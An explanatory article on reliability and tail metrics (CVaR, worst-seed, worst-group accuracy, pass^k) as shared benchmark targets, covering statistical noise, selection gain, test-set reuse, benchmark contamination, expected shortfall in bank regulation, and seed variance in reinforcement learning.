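# Reliability and tail metrics as shared benchmark targets

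## Average scores, tail scores and shared leaderboards

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a standard test that developers use to compare their systems. Its makers choose a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or repairing a fault in a program, and collect test items with known answers. They give each system a single score, usually the share of items it gets right, and a public leaderboard ranks the systems by that score. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, served as a benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Many leaderboards now rank language models, the programs behind chatbots, or agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. A score that many teams try to raise on the same test is a shared target, and it matters because research and funding tend to follow the top-ranked systems.

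Most of these scores are averages, and an average can be the same whether failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in one. For example, two customer-service agents that attempt the same five tasks many times could both average 80%. System A might succeed in 80% of its attempts at every task, while System B always succeeds at four tasks and always fails the fifth.

| | System A | System B |
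|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each of tasks 1 to 4 | 80% | 100% |
| Success rate on task 5 | 80% | 0% |
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Lowest success rate on any task | 80% | 0% |
| Chance that four trials of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks | 41% | 80% |
| Expected lowest score in ten runs through the five tasks | 51% | 80% |

(The last two rows assume that trials succeed or fail independently.) A business that can hand the fifth task to a human clerk would do well to pick system B, while one that needs some chance of success on every task would pick A. The average doesn't help with this choice, and the bottom three rows give conflicting results because random failures affect them differently from failures that recur on the same cases.

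A tail metric is a score computed from the worst part of a set of results, or one that counts a set of trials as failed if any trial fails. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst-seed score is the lowest result among runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or test environment. Worst-group accuracy is a system's lowest accuracy on any of several predefined groups of test examples. The score pass^k is the chance that all k trials of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks, so pass^1 is the ordinary average success rate. If each task in the table counts as a group, system B's worst-group accuracy and its CVaR at α = 20% are both 0%, yet its pass^4 is nearly twice that of system A.

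A tail score can replace the average on a leaderboard only if it is stable enough to rank systems and stays meaningful once many teams compete to raise it. Researchers have studied both properties in average scores for more than ten years, and their findings are the natural standard of comparison for tail scores.

### Noise in a single score

A test set is a sample. Had its makers drawn other items of the same kind, the same system would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited items would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the calculation for language models. For a success rate p on n independent items, each either right or wrong, it is

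SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score is the usual 95% confidence interval. A system that gets 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points, and its interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. On 100 items the standard error is 4 points and the interval runs from 72% to 88%. Because n stands under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

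The formula assumes that items are independent, and many tests violate that assumption. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to get them all wrong. After allowing for this, Miller computed a standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model on DROP, compared with 0.44 from the simple method. Repeated trials of one task are correlated in the same way. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, answering every question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions and only more questions will reduce it.

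Comparing two systems is somewhat easier when both take the same test. If they tend to fail the same items, much of the noise cancels when their results are compared item by item. For two systems near 80% on 500 items, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 percentage points if their results are uncorrelated and 1.8 points if they correlate at 0.5.

Leaderboards still rank systems on gaps far smaller than this. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by mean accuracy on six tests. In 391 of the pairs, the data did not support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors. This leaderboard is an extreme case, with nearly 400 models on one scale. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library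 for such checks, re-analyzed another public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

### Why minima come out low and maxima high

Taking the lowest of several noisy scores biases the result downward, and taking the highest biases it upward. Suppose a test has five groups of 100 items and a system's true accuracy is exactly 80% in each. The five measured accuracies will scatter around 80%, and the lowest will average about 75% because it comes from whichever group scored worst by chance. The bias in the lowest score fades when one group is much harder than the rest, since that group then comes last nearly every time.

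When many equally good systems take a test, the luckiest one tops the leaderboard with a score that overstates its quality. This selection gain grows slowly with the number of entries and in direct proportion to the standard error. With independent noise, the best of ten equally good entries scores on average 1.5 standard errors above their common true score, the best of 100 scores 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.2 above it.

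Suppose 100 entries all have a true success rate of 80%. On a 500-item test, the standard error is 1.8 points and the selection gain is about 4.5 points, so the winner will score about 84.5%. On a 100-item test, the standard error is 4 points and the gain is about 10 points, so the winner will score about 90%. This is a problem for tail metrics, because a score that uses only the worst fifth of a 500-item test rests on 100 cases, and a score based on fewer cases is easier to top by luck. A leaderboard of worst-group scores has both errors. Taking the minimum over groups lowers every system's score, and first place tends to go to a system whose score was lowered least.

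Real entries are rarely equal, and luck has little effect on their ranking when the true differences are much larger than the standard error. Their noise is also not independent, because they all answer the same items. If the noise in every pair of entries has correlation ρ, the top entry's gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best of 100 entries then gains 1.8 standard errors instead of 2.5 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.8 when ρ is 0.9.

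The correlation is hard to pin down in practice. Yang and Chen trained five close variants of one small language model and gave them two tests, MMLU with 14,042 questions on academic subjects and GSM8K with 1,319 arithmetic problems. When all items were pooled, the variants' results correlated at about 0.9. But the ranking score was the plain mean of the two test accuracies, and its correlation was only 0.46, because GSM8K contributed 91% of the noise despite having under a tenth of the items. When a score gives equal weight to parts of unequal size, the noise of the smallest part carries through to the whole, and a score based on a single small part has no other parts to dilute its noise. The estimate also depended heavily on the method. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

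### Repeated use of one test set

Selection gain arises even if every team enters once and never looks at the results. Over time, a target can also become less reliable in three other ways, which call for different remedies. Test-set reuse means that teams repeatedly use the same test set to choose between versions of their systems, until their choices fit the quirks of those items. Contamination means that test items or their answers reach a model's training data or its prompt. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, covers cases in which a team raises the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. It is often worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A new test set drawn from the same source exposes reuse and contamination, as long as it stays unseen. It may not expose the problem Goodhart's law describes, since a trick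 that works on the old items can work just as well on new ones.

In theory, reusing a test set can make its scores much less accurate. If k systems are all built before anyone sees a result, the largest error among their scores on n test items grows roughly as √(log(k)/n). If each team can look at earlier scores before designing its next entry, the error can grow as √(k/n). For 1,000 entries on 4,000 items, these expressions are about 0.04 and 0.5, ignoring constants.

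*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a participant can score well on a public leaderboard without any skill at the task. It considers competitions like those the company Kaggle hosts, where participants submit answers to a test with hidden labels. Kaggle scores each submission on one part of the test set for a public leaderboard and keeps the rest for a private leaderboard that decides the prizes. In the paper's attack, the participant submits random guesses to a yes-or-no problem, keeps the guesses that score above 50% on the public leaderboard, and takes their majority vote on each item. The vote does very well on the 4,000 labels behind the public leaderboard but no better than a coin toss on the other 8,000.

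Under the Ladder, a leaderboard host reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the participant sees the previous best again, so small accidental improvements give them no information to build on. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than its square root.

Blum and Hardt found very little for the Ladder to correct in a real contest, though, where 200 teams had made 1,785 valid submissions predicting the quality of photographs. Public and private scores agreed to within ordinary sampling noise, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. Blum and Hardt suggested that this was because people who react only when they clearly beat the previous best are already following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

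Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) provided stronger evidence in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, after nearly ten years of heavy use. They took images from the original sources, followed the original labeling instructions, and tested a wide range of published models. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

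The pattern across models suggests that something other than overfitting caused a drop of that size. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: random sampling error, adaptation to the old test set, and a real difference between the old and new images. With 10,000 new images, sampling error accounts for about one point. Adaptation should have hurt the newest models most, because their designers had the longest history of results to learn from, but newer models tended to lose less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with 1.7 points. AlexNet, one of the oldest neural networks in the study, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet, while the previous leader lost 10.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest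 candidates. After a decade of reuse, the order of the models hardly changed on the new tests, although even a careful attempt to repeat the original tests did not reproduce the absolute accuracies.

Kaggle's archive allowed a cleaner check, because the public and private parts of a test set normally come from one random split. Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public with private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Where they found signs of overfitting among the best entries, it usually amounted to less than one point of accuracy. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy showed larger gaps. One had a non-random split, and the other four had tiny test sets: one had 90 public items, two had 100 and 209 private items, and one had recordings from only seven people. They tentatively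 suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against this kind of overfitting. Benchmarks for agents often have only a few hundred tasks, and the worst group within a test has even fewer.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that reuse did so little harm because models resemble one another. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and measured how often both were right or both wrong about the same image. The models agreed in this sense on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. A new model that makes nearly the same mistakes as earlier ones has little chance of scoring higher by luck, so by their calculation a test set can serve about four times as many models as the standard bound allows. For a test with ImageNet's 50,000 images, that bound already allows about 257,000 models,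 chosen in advance, before one of them is likely to score more than a percentage point away from its true accuracy. With 500 items, even a single model whose true accuracy is 80% will miss that margin more often than not. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, adds that tests with many possible answers per item are harder to overfit than yes-or-no tests.

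Recent experiments mostly confirm that tuning on the test data inflates a single average score only slightly. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and chose their settings on the test data, against standard practice. This raised the scores by a real but usually small amount, often less than the noise from other sources, such as how they split the data. When they tuned every model in the comparison this way, the ranking stayed essentially the same.

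The reassurance may not carry over to leaderboards that publish many numbers per system. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the test-set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the level given by the √k theory. Intuitively, a single score produces few new records, but with ten criteria a great many entries can be the best under some weighting, and each of them reveals information about the hidden items. They then attacked four language-model benchmarks using random combinations of existing models. When the leaderboard revealed results for each task, the attack produced a system that ranked first on the reused test but not on held-out data in 95% of trials on average. When it revealed only new records of the overall score, the rate was 49%. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi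 leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, a leaderboard that publishes accuracy for each group, as tail metrics encourage, gives out this richer kind of feedback.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

This work on reuse concerned benchmarks that either record every entry publicly or keep the final test secret. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that began in 2023, works differently. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each system. By 2025 it was the most watched leaderboard in the field.

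Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about two million of these contests and found that some companies deliberately exploited selection gain by testing many unreleased versions under false names and publishing only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 such versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. To measure this gain, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

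Arena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this. It replied that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping error margins, and that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows. It estimated that a provider that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

The two sides are closer than they sound. The margins on the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10, so two equal models should often differ by 15 points or so, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a provider can still benefit from this noise by publishing the better of two results, even when the margins overlap. Arena's own figure of 11 points is consistent with this. The best of 50 equal entries gains about 2.2 standard errors, so 11 points corresponds to a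 standard error of 5, which is plausible for the larger number of votes. Arena's best argument is about fresh votes, which do bring a lucky rating back down. A benchmark with a fixed list of items gets no new votes, so a lucky score stays on the board. According to Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (version of April 30, 2026), providers may still test several versions in private, and a rating from such a test counts as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the public release.

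Goodhart's law still applies when a leaderboard collects fresh votes. In April 2025 Arena acknowledged that the Llama 4 entry on its leaderboard had been a version customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Votes for such a version may accurately record voters' preferences, but they are weak evidence about the model that other people can download. Singh and colleagues found a related effect with training data. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test modeled on the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as its judge, so the size of the effect on the real leaderboard remains unknown.

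### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks supplied the clearest case of contamination. SWE-bench takes problems that volunteers have already solved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the original problem report and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became the standard measure for coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting the score and advised others to stop as well.

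OpenAI gave two reasons, one of which concerned the grading. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that were missing from the problem report, such as a particular name for a new function. The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks still make up about 82 of its 500. If those tasks were truly impossible, a system that solved tasks legitimately could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

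The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI had one of its models question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 rounds per task to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the problem report did not. The probe shows that some tasks had leaked but doesn't estimate how many points the leak added to scores. A model that has memorized a fix will probably produce it on every trial, so on tail metrics its memorization will look like reliable skill.

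OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but soon withdrew the recommendation. The top score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The top score was therefore higher than the share of sound tasks, about 70%. This was possible because some of the broken tasks had hidden tests so loose that incomplete repairs passed.

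Benchmarks outside programming have leaked too, and the leaks also affect base models, the raw models from which developers build their assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found base models that could recite complete test questions along with reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

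## Conditional value-at-risk and its use as a banking rule, 2000 to today

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the oldest of the four tail metrics and the only one that regulators have made compulsory. It came out of finance, where banks in the 1990s measured a portfolio's risk by its value-at-risk. Both measures are defined by the distribution of losses over a fixed period, such as the next ten days, and a small share α of worst cases. Value-at-risk is the smallest loss in that share (a quantile of the distribution), so at α = 1% the portfolio loses more than its value-at-risk in 1% of cases. CVaR is the average loss in those worst cases. Banks label the level by the remaining 99%, as in "99% value-at-risk", and they and their regulators usually call CVaR expected shortfall.

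In finance, CVaR is the mean of the highest losses. For benchmarks, where higher scores are better, CVaR is the mean of the lowest α share of scores, so a higher CVaR is better. Suppose ten runs of a system score 0.95, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.20. The mean is 0.819. At α = 0.2 the tail consists of the last two runs, so value-at-risk is 0.60 and CVaR is 0.40. If the last run had scored 0.80, the mean would rise by 0.06 and CVaR by 0.30, because that run counts for a tenth of the mean and half of CVaR. If it had scored zero, value-at-risk would still be 0.60, but CVaR would fall to 0.30.

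### The formula and the case against value-at-risk

The definition suggests a calculation in two steps: find the edge of the tail, then average what lies beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, which appeared in a journal in 2000, merged the steps into one minimization. For a loss L,

CVaR = the minimum over c of c + (1/α) · E[max(L − c, 0)]

where E is the average over all outcomes and c is a trial value for the edge. For a score S the signs flip:

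CVaR = the maximum over c of c − (1/α) · E[max(c − S, 0)]

In the ten runs, c = 0.50 gives 0.35 and c = 0.90 gives 0.39. Every c from 0.60 to 0.88 gives the maximum, 0.40, and the lowest of these, 0.60, is the value-at-risk.

In practice, an investor who wants the portfolio with the lowest CVaR can search over portfolios and c at the same time. If losses depend on the holdings in a simple enough way, the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. With a finite list of scenarios, the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve quickly even for large portfolios. Value-at-risk can have many local minima, so a search can stop at one that isn't the global minimum.

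Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, argued that value-at-risk also measures the wrong quantity. It gives the smallest loss among the worst α of cases, but a risk manager would more naturally want to know the expected loss in those cases. Two portfolios can have the same value-at-risk and very different losses beyond it.

The main complaint against value-at-risk was that it can rise when a bank spreads its risks. A sensible measure should be subadditive, meaning that the risk of two holdings together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. For example, suppose two loans of $100 each have an independent 4% chance of total default, and α is 5%. Each loan alone has a value-at-risk of zero, because its chance of default is below 5%. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, so the pair has a value-at-risk of $100. A bank that set capital branch by branch, with one loan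 in each, would hold no capital against the loans, even though their combined value-at-risk is $100. The CVaR of each loan is $80 and that of the pair is $103, well under the sum of $160.

Acerbi and Tasche also settled how to treat ties. When many outcomes equal the edge value, averaging all of them would take in more than the share α, so their definition counts only enough of the tied outcomes to fill the share. This matters little for portfolios, whose losses are rarely identical, but it matters for a benchmark with pass/fail items, where all passes tie with each other and so do all failures.

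### CVaR as the worst subpopulation

Machine-learning researchers took an interest in CVaR because it also describes the worst-scoring subpopulation. CVaR at level α equals the lowest average over any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. That subpopulation consists of the lowest-scoring cases, taken until they fill the share, because adding any further case could only raise the average. In the ten runs, no group of two or more runs averages less than 0.40.

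A good CVaR therefore guarantees a level of performance even for groups that nobody has named. *Just Train Twice* (2021) notes that the CVaR of the losses is an upper bound on the worst loss among these unknown groups when α is close to the smallest group's share. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) bases a test for finished models on this. One of its examples is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's errors look fairly even by age or by race alone but vary a lot across combinations of the two. The smallest racial group aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the patients, so the paper suggests α = 5%, which covers every group at least that large. A user who has no natural α can instead fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the model still meets it.

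The guarantee can be too strict if a subpopulation may be any set of cases, because the worst one is then just a collection of the model's mistakes with nothing else in common. Li and colleagues consider only subpopulations that can be described by chosen attributes, such as age, race or prompt length. They predict the average loss for each combination of attributes, then take the CVaR of the predictions. This introduces a new error because those averages are not observed directly. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, had proposed a correction for this error in a closely related test. Li and colleagues say that the correction does not work as intended and that its proof contains important errors, and they supply their own.

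### Why estimates of CVaR are noisy

An estimate of CVaR from n outcomes depends mostly on the αn worst of them. In a large sample its standard error is approximately

SE = (1/α) · √(Var[max(q − S, 0)] / n)

where q is the value-at-risk. If scores follow a normal distribution, this comes to 1.5 times the standard error of the mean at α = 20%, 2.5 times at 5% and 4.6 times at 1%. Matching the precision of the mean at α = 5% would take six times as many items. The ratio can go as high as 1/α when all of the variation lies in the tail, and the ten runs are close to that case.

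In 2007, Brown proved a bound on the error of a CVaR estimate that holds for any sample size and any continuous distribution on a known range. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), a study of planning under incomplete information, restates it for losses. For scores between 0 and 1, the estimate from n outcomes overstates the true CVaR by more than √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)) with probability at most δ, and understates it by more than (1/α)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For 500 outcomes, α = 20% and δ = 5%, the two limits are 0.45 and 0.27, compared with 0.055 for the mean under the usual bound of this type. Reducing the larger limit to 0.05 would take about 41,000 outcomes. Real errors are normally far smaller, since the bound has to cover the worst possible distribution, and later bounds that use the gaps between the sorted outcomes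 are tighter. Still, Brown's bound gives no useful guarantee for a benchmark with a few hundred tasks. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) spells out that the distribution must be continuous, which also rules out plain pass/fail results.

In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) tested how far a single observation can move each estimate, using 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives from the bank Société Générale. At the 99% level, value-at-risk was $8.9 million and expected shortfall was $9.3 million. They then added one more loss and varied its size. Value-at-risk hardly changed, however large the loss, while expected shortfall grew in proportion to it, rising by about 12% for a loss of $20 million. They also proved that no measure built as a weighted average of quantiles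 can be both robust and subadditive. Such a measure is subadditive only if it gives the most extreme losses at least as much weight as milder ones, and any weight on the most extreme losses lets one of them move the estimate without limit. They proposed leaving out the most extreme outcomes and averaging the rest of the tail, which makes the measure robust but no longer subadditive.

This criticism matters less for benchmarks. Cont and colleagues acknowledge that even the ordinary mean is not robust by the same standard. Benchmark scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so changing one result can move CVaR by at most 1/(αn), or 0.01 for 500 items at α = 20%. Trimming the worst outcomes from a reliability score would also remove the failures it is meant to count.

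The more relevant problem is that CVaR estimates can be much too favorable when someone chooses a portfolio, or a system, because its estimate looks good. In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (2009), published in 2011 as *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization*, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn simulated an investor who picks the portfolio of five stock indexes with the lowest CVaR in past data. Because they had written the simulation, they knew each portfolio's true CVaR. The estimates were slightly too favorable for randomly drawn portfolios, and the error was generally larger for optimized ones. With 50 months of data and a heavy tail of losses, the investor's CVaR estimates ranged from 11% to 50% of the investment per month, while the true figures ranged from 27% to 106%.

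This is another case of selection gain, with portfolios instead of leaderboard entries. Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda (2013), in *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization*, trace it to the small portion of scenarios on which the estimate depends. Lim and colleagues used the 99% level for part of their comparison. At that level, the tail of a 50-month sample amounts to half an observation, so the estimate is just the loss in the worst month. Minimizing variance gave more dependable portfolios in most of their simulations, even though an investor with perfect knowledge would choose the same portfolio by either criterion when returns are normal. The exception was the market with the heaviest tail, where the CVaR portfolios improved faster as the data grew.

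### Expected shortfall as a banking rule

In its 2016 standard for market risk, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, replaced value-at-risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%. For normally distributed losses the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change alone would barely change a bank's capital requirement. The difference is larger when the tail is heavier. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common stand-in for market returns, the new measure is about 7% higher than the old one. Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists value-at-risk as the measure in the European Union's insurance rules and expected shortfall as the measure in the Swiss ones.

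Banks may calculate expected shortfall with their own models, and a lower figure means less required capital, so supervisors use backtesting to catch models that are too optimistic. Backtesting compares past forecasts with what then happened. The Committee kept value-at-risk for this purpose, and it is simple to check. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 99% forecast about two or three times, and ten times would be very unlikely. An equally direct check of expected shortfall would compare the forecast with the average loss on the six or so worst days of the year.

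Scarce data was only part of the difficulty. Gneiting showed in 2011 that expected shortfall (CVaR) is not elicitable, which means that no scoring rule makes the true value the forecaster's uniquely best answer. Such rules exist for the mean, where squared error is one, and for value-at-risk. An example shows why CVaR has none. One system always scores 0.4. Another scores 0 in a tenth of cases and 0.8 otherwise. At α = 20% both have a CVaR of 0.4, so a suitable rule would make 0.4 the best forecast for each. Because the expected penalty for an even mixture of the two is the average of their separate penalties, 0.4 would also be the best forecast for the mixture, but the mixture's CVaR is 0.3.

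The finding alarmed regulators. Wang, in *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation*, quotes a question from a consultation document about "challenges in delivering robust backtesting" after a move to expected shortfall. Acerbi and Székely replied in 2014 that elicitability matters for comparing rival forecasts, but that a supervisor can test a single bank's model without it. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that value-at-risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, so a scoring rule exists for a bank that reports both. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula helps show why, because CVaR is an ordinary average once c is fixed at the value-at-risk, and averages are easy to score. A benchmark organizer does not face the problem in this form, because the organizer computes CVaR from results and nobody has to forecast it.

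Danielsson had raised a broader objection in 2002, when banking rules still used value-at-risk. He applied Goodhart's law to finance and argued that a risk model breaks down once regulators rely on it. The model describes markets in which traders act for different reasons. If all banks must cut risk when the same measure rises, they sell the same assets at the same time, prices fall further, and the old data no longer describe the market.

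Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, replied that the damage depends on the measure. Earlier comparisons, such as the one by Cont and colleagues, had applied value-at-risk and expected shortfall to the same portfolio, but banks build different portfolios under different rules. Under value-at-risk, a bank has an incentive to concentrate all of its tail risk in an event just too rare to register. Suppose a bank sells insurance that costs it $100 million in an event it believes has a 0.9% chance. Its 99% value-at-risk, ignoring the premium, is zero. If the true chance is 1.1%, value-at-risk is $100 million. The 97.5% expected shortfall is $36 million in the first case and $44 million in the second, so the bank cannot hide the risk, and a small error in the model has only a small effect. Embrechts and colleagues proved versions of this for a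 wide class of problems. They concluded that every risk measure gets worse when used as a target, but that value-at-risk does so much more than most.

That answers only part of Danielsson's argument, because it covers a bank that optimizes against a slightly wrong model. Danielsson's main worry was that banks acting together change the market, which they can do under either rule. The result also conflicts less than it seems to with the simulations by Lim and colleagues. Embrechts and colleagues compared expected shortfall with value-at-risk and assumed a model close to the truth, while Lim and colleagues compared it with variance and estimated the tail from a few dozen months of data. CVaR is hard to game by hiding failures just past a threshold, but picking a lucky winner from a small sample can easily lead to an overestimate. These works are all theory or simulation, and none measured how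 banks' portfolios changed after the rule changed.

### CVaR on the outputs of language models

With language models, researchers have mainly used CVaR to train or constrain a single system. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raises the average of a reward that stands for people's preferences, and a few harmful answers among thousands barely lower that average. In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues proposed RA-RLHF, which raises the CVaR of the reward instead, so training concentrates on the worst answers. RA-RLHF fixes the risk level α in advance. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that takes the risk level as an input, so users can choose how cautious it should be each time they run it, including at levels not used in training.

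Other methods leave the model unchanged. Prompt Risk Control, by Zollo and colleagues (2024), chooses among candidate prompts using a statistical upper bound on a risk measure such as the CVaR of the loss. Using a bound instead of the raw estimate gives some protection against selection gain, because a prompt that looks safe on little data still has a high bound. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses the cost of human ratings. Automatic tools such as Detoxify can rate the harmfulness of any number of answers, but their ratings may not match people's. The method calibrates the automatic ratings against human ones, then keeps the CVaR of human-rated harm below a chosen limit, with a finite-sample guarantee. As with any calibration, its reliability depends on how closely the rated answers match those the model gives in use.

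None of the best-known public leaderboards ranks systems by CVaR. Doing so would add little on a pass/fail test with one trial per task. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that the CVaR of the error on such a test is the ordinary error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. At α = 20%, a system with 90% accuracy overall has 50% accuracy on its worst 20% of tasks, one with 85% has 25%, and every system at or below 80% has zero. The ranking is the same as by average accuracy, except that all the systems with zero tie.

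CVaR adds information when each task has a success rate between 0 and 1. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, five classifiers are each right on 90% of items, and on any given item at least four of them are right. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of zero at α = 10%. A system that picks one of the five at random for each item has the same average accuracy but a CVaR of 80%.

An agent benchmark could estimate such success rates by repeating each task, but it would need many trials. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time at every task in a large benchmark, like system A in the earlier table, its true CVaR at α = 20% is 80%. With four trials per task, the measured CVaR is only about 49%, because the tail is made up of the tasks the agent happened to fail most often. With 16 trials it is still only 65%. With a single trial it is zero, the same as for an agent like system B that always fails a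 fifth of the tasks.

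## Worst-seed reporting in reinforcement learning and agent tests, from 2018

Researchers in reinforcement learning had to deal with results that varied between repeated runs before anyone tested language-model agents. A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, for example by playing a video game or moving a simulated robot. Two training runs that differ only in their seed, which determines their random choices, can produce one program that plays well and another that never learns the game.

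Henderson, Islam and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017, published at a conference in 2018). They trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). The p-value should not be taken too literally, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of those splits will look lopsided by chance. But a researcher who runs only five seeds per algorithm can't tell whether those five are unrepresentative.

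The same uncertainty affected comparisons between algorithms. On a simulated walking robot, ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG on average, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 81% worse to 112% better. TRPO's scores varied very little on a one-legged hopping robot, so the number of seeds a comparison needs depends on both the algorithm and the task.

Henderson and colleagues also pointed out that some well-known papers had trained an algorithm several times and reported only the best few runs, which made results look better than they were. Suppose, here and in the examples below, that an algorithm's scores across seeds are normally distributed with a mean of 80 points and a standard deviation of 5. The best three of ten runs will average about 85. Other papers averaged fewer than five runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer noted in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) that every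 paper in the review by Henderson and colleagues, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

Worst-seed reporting publishes the run that an average of the best few would leave out. Henderson and colleagues recommended more seeds, significance tests and full disclosure of settings, but they did not propose worst-seed reporting. Their advice is still current. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the warning "A single lucky seed is not evidence."

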